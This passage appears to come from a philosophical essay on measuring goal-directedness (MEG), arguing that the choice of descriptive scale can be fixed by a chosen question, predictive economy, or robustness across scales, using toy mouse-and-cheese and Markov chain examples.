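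| Noble: no level is privileged a priori | Nobody can rank the levels before investigating | Whether evidence can rank them |
| *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*: agency needs four commitments | Judgments of agency depend on a frame | Whether some frames are better than others |
| Rajcic and Søgaard: one can always add a condition to a goal | There may be no fact about some very fine distinctions | Whether there are facts about coarser goals |

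Calculations with MEG are enough to establish that measured goal-directedness depends on the chosen description. The case that this choice is arbitrary is much weaker, because it requires showing that no reason favours one description over another, and most of these arguments don't show that. Rajcic and Søgaard come closest to denying that there are facts about goals, but they also write that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it's absent, and they accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings.

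### Fixing the question first

If dependence doesn't make the choice of scale arbitrary, we need reasons for choosing one scale over another. The philosopher Stephen Yablo offered one in 1992 when he suggested that a cause should be proportional to its effect. He imagined a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet triangle, "red" explains the peck better than "scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. "Coloured" would be too broad, because the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at blue. James Woodward has defended a similar idea within his interventionist account of causation.

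For a Markov chain, proportionality suggests merging two present states if they give the same probabilities for every answer to a chosen question about the future. If we ask whether the four-state system will be in state 4 next, this rule gives {1,2,3},{4}. If state 3 instead led to state 4 with probability 0.1, the rule would give {1,2},{3},{4}, because state 3 would no longer give the same probability as states 1 and 2.

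The rule also covers the case in which the system's state never changes and CP can't distinguish most of the partitions. Two blocks are enough to tell whether the system will be in {1,2} or {3,4}, but finding the exact state requires all four. Neither scale is privileged in the strict sense, because the observer chooses the question, but once the question is chosen, the scale that answers it is fixed.

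The same rule gives a reason to merge the mouse's gaits. If every gait to the right leads to the cheese, the choice of gait doesn't affect whether the mouse gets it, so merging them leaves two actions and a MEG of 0.193. But the rule doesn't determine the baseline.

But a small change can break exact proportionality. Suppose running reaches the cheese only 99% of the time because the mouse occasionally slips. Running now has to be a separate action, and MEG drops from 0.193 to about 0.04, although the mouse's behaviour has barely changed. To avoid this, the observer must also choose how small a difference to ignore.

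Another reason to prefer one scale is that it predicts well for the length of its description. Suppose a mouse always goes right, choosing the far square 60% of the time and the near one 40%. Describing its preference between the squares improves predictions by 0.02 nats per trip compared with "go right". If the extra detail takes ln 2 = 0.69 nats to state, the total improvement first exceeds this added length on the 35th trip. With fewer trips, the coarser goal is the better description.

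The best scale by this standard therefore depends on how much evidence the observer has and on the penalty assigned to each description. But as the observer records more trips, any real difference in behaviour eventually improves predictions enough to outweigh a fixed penalty, and the description leaves out only distinctions that never improve predictions. In the long run, the choice of penalty stops mattering and the result approaches the proportional description. The result still depends on the question and on the conditions under which someone observes the mouse.

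Dennett's account of real patterns fits this approach, since he argued that Martians who predicted Wall Street from its particles would still miss objective patterns in human behaviour. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) discusses this argument and describes tiny nickel spheres floating on water. In an alternating magnetic field, the spheres assemble into snake-like chains that swim and pick up loose spheres, growing and speeding up as they do. The chains look like hungry predators, although ordinary physics explains them completely.

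On beim Graben's account, the observer chooses the context for a coarse description, but a context produces new properties only if it brings some stability to the fine level, as thermal equilibrium does for temperature. This usefully limits the observer's freedom, but stability isn't enough for a goal. To show that a chain is hunting, we would have to find that the goal "collect more spheres" predicts its path better than erratic drifting does.

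### Conclusions that hold at many grains

An observer who can't justify one exact scale can still ask which conclusions hold across a range of scales. This is a weaker standard than identifying a privileged scale, but a stronger one than reporting the result from a single arbitrary description. Suppose one mouse goes right, towards the cheese, 80% of the time and another 95%. The table gives each mouse's MEG, with a minus sign if the mouse goes right less often than chance, as MacDermott and colleagues allow.

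| Labels | 80% mouse | 95% mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 0.193 | 0.495 |
| Left, three right gaits | 0.007 | 0.144 |
| Three left gaits, right | 0.666 | 1.133 |
| Left, nine right gaits | −0.044 | 0.017 |

The scores vary widely, but the 95% mouse always scores higher for any list of actions, provided that both mice share the list and each action leads to a definite side. The signed score, which measures distance from chance, always increases with how often a mouse goes right. An observer can therefore rank these mice without settling how many gaits there are.

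The claim that the 80% mouse is directed at the cheese fails once more than 80% of the labels lead right, so it is less robust than the same claim about the 95% mouse, which holds until the share passes 95%. Instead of a single score, a researcher could report the range of shares over which each claim holds.

The observer still has to decide which descriptions to include. If every description counts, almost nothing is robust, because leaving out the position of the cheese can reduce even a perfect mouse's MEG to 0. It is sensible to include only descriptions that correctly predict how often the mouse succeeds. The corresponding rule for a Markov chain is to include only consistent partitions. In the four-state system, every consistent partition shows that the system never enters or leaves state 4, except the single block, which doesn't distinguish state 4 from the other states.

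Agreement also counts for less if the descriptions are nearly the same. Ten lists that differ only in how they divide the mouse's gaits all use the same cheese, maze and kind of baseline. If the mouse is going right because that side is warmer, all ten will be wrong.
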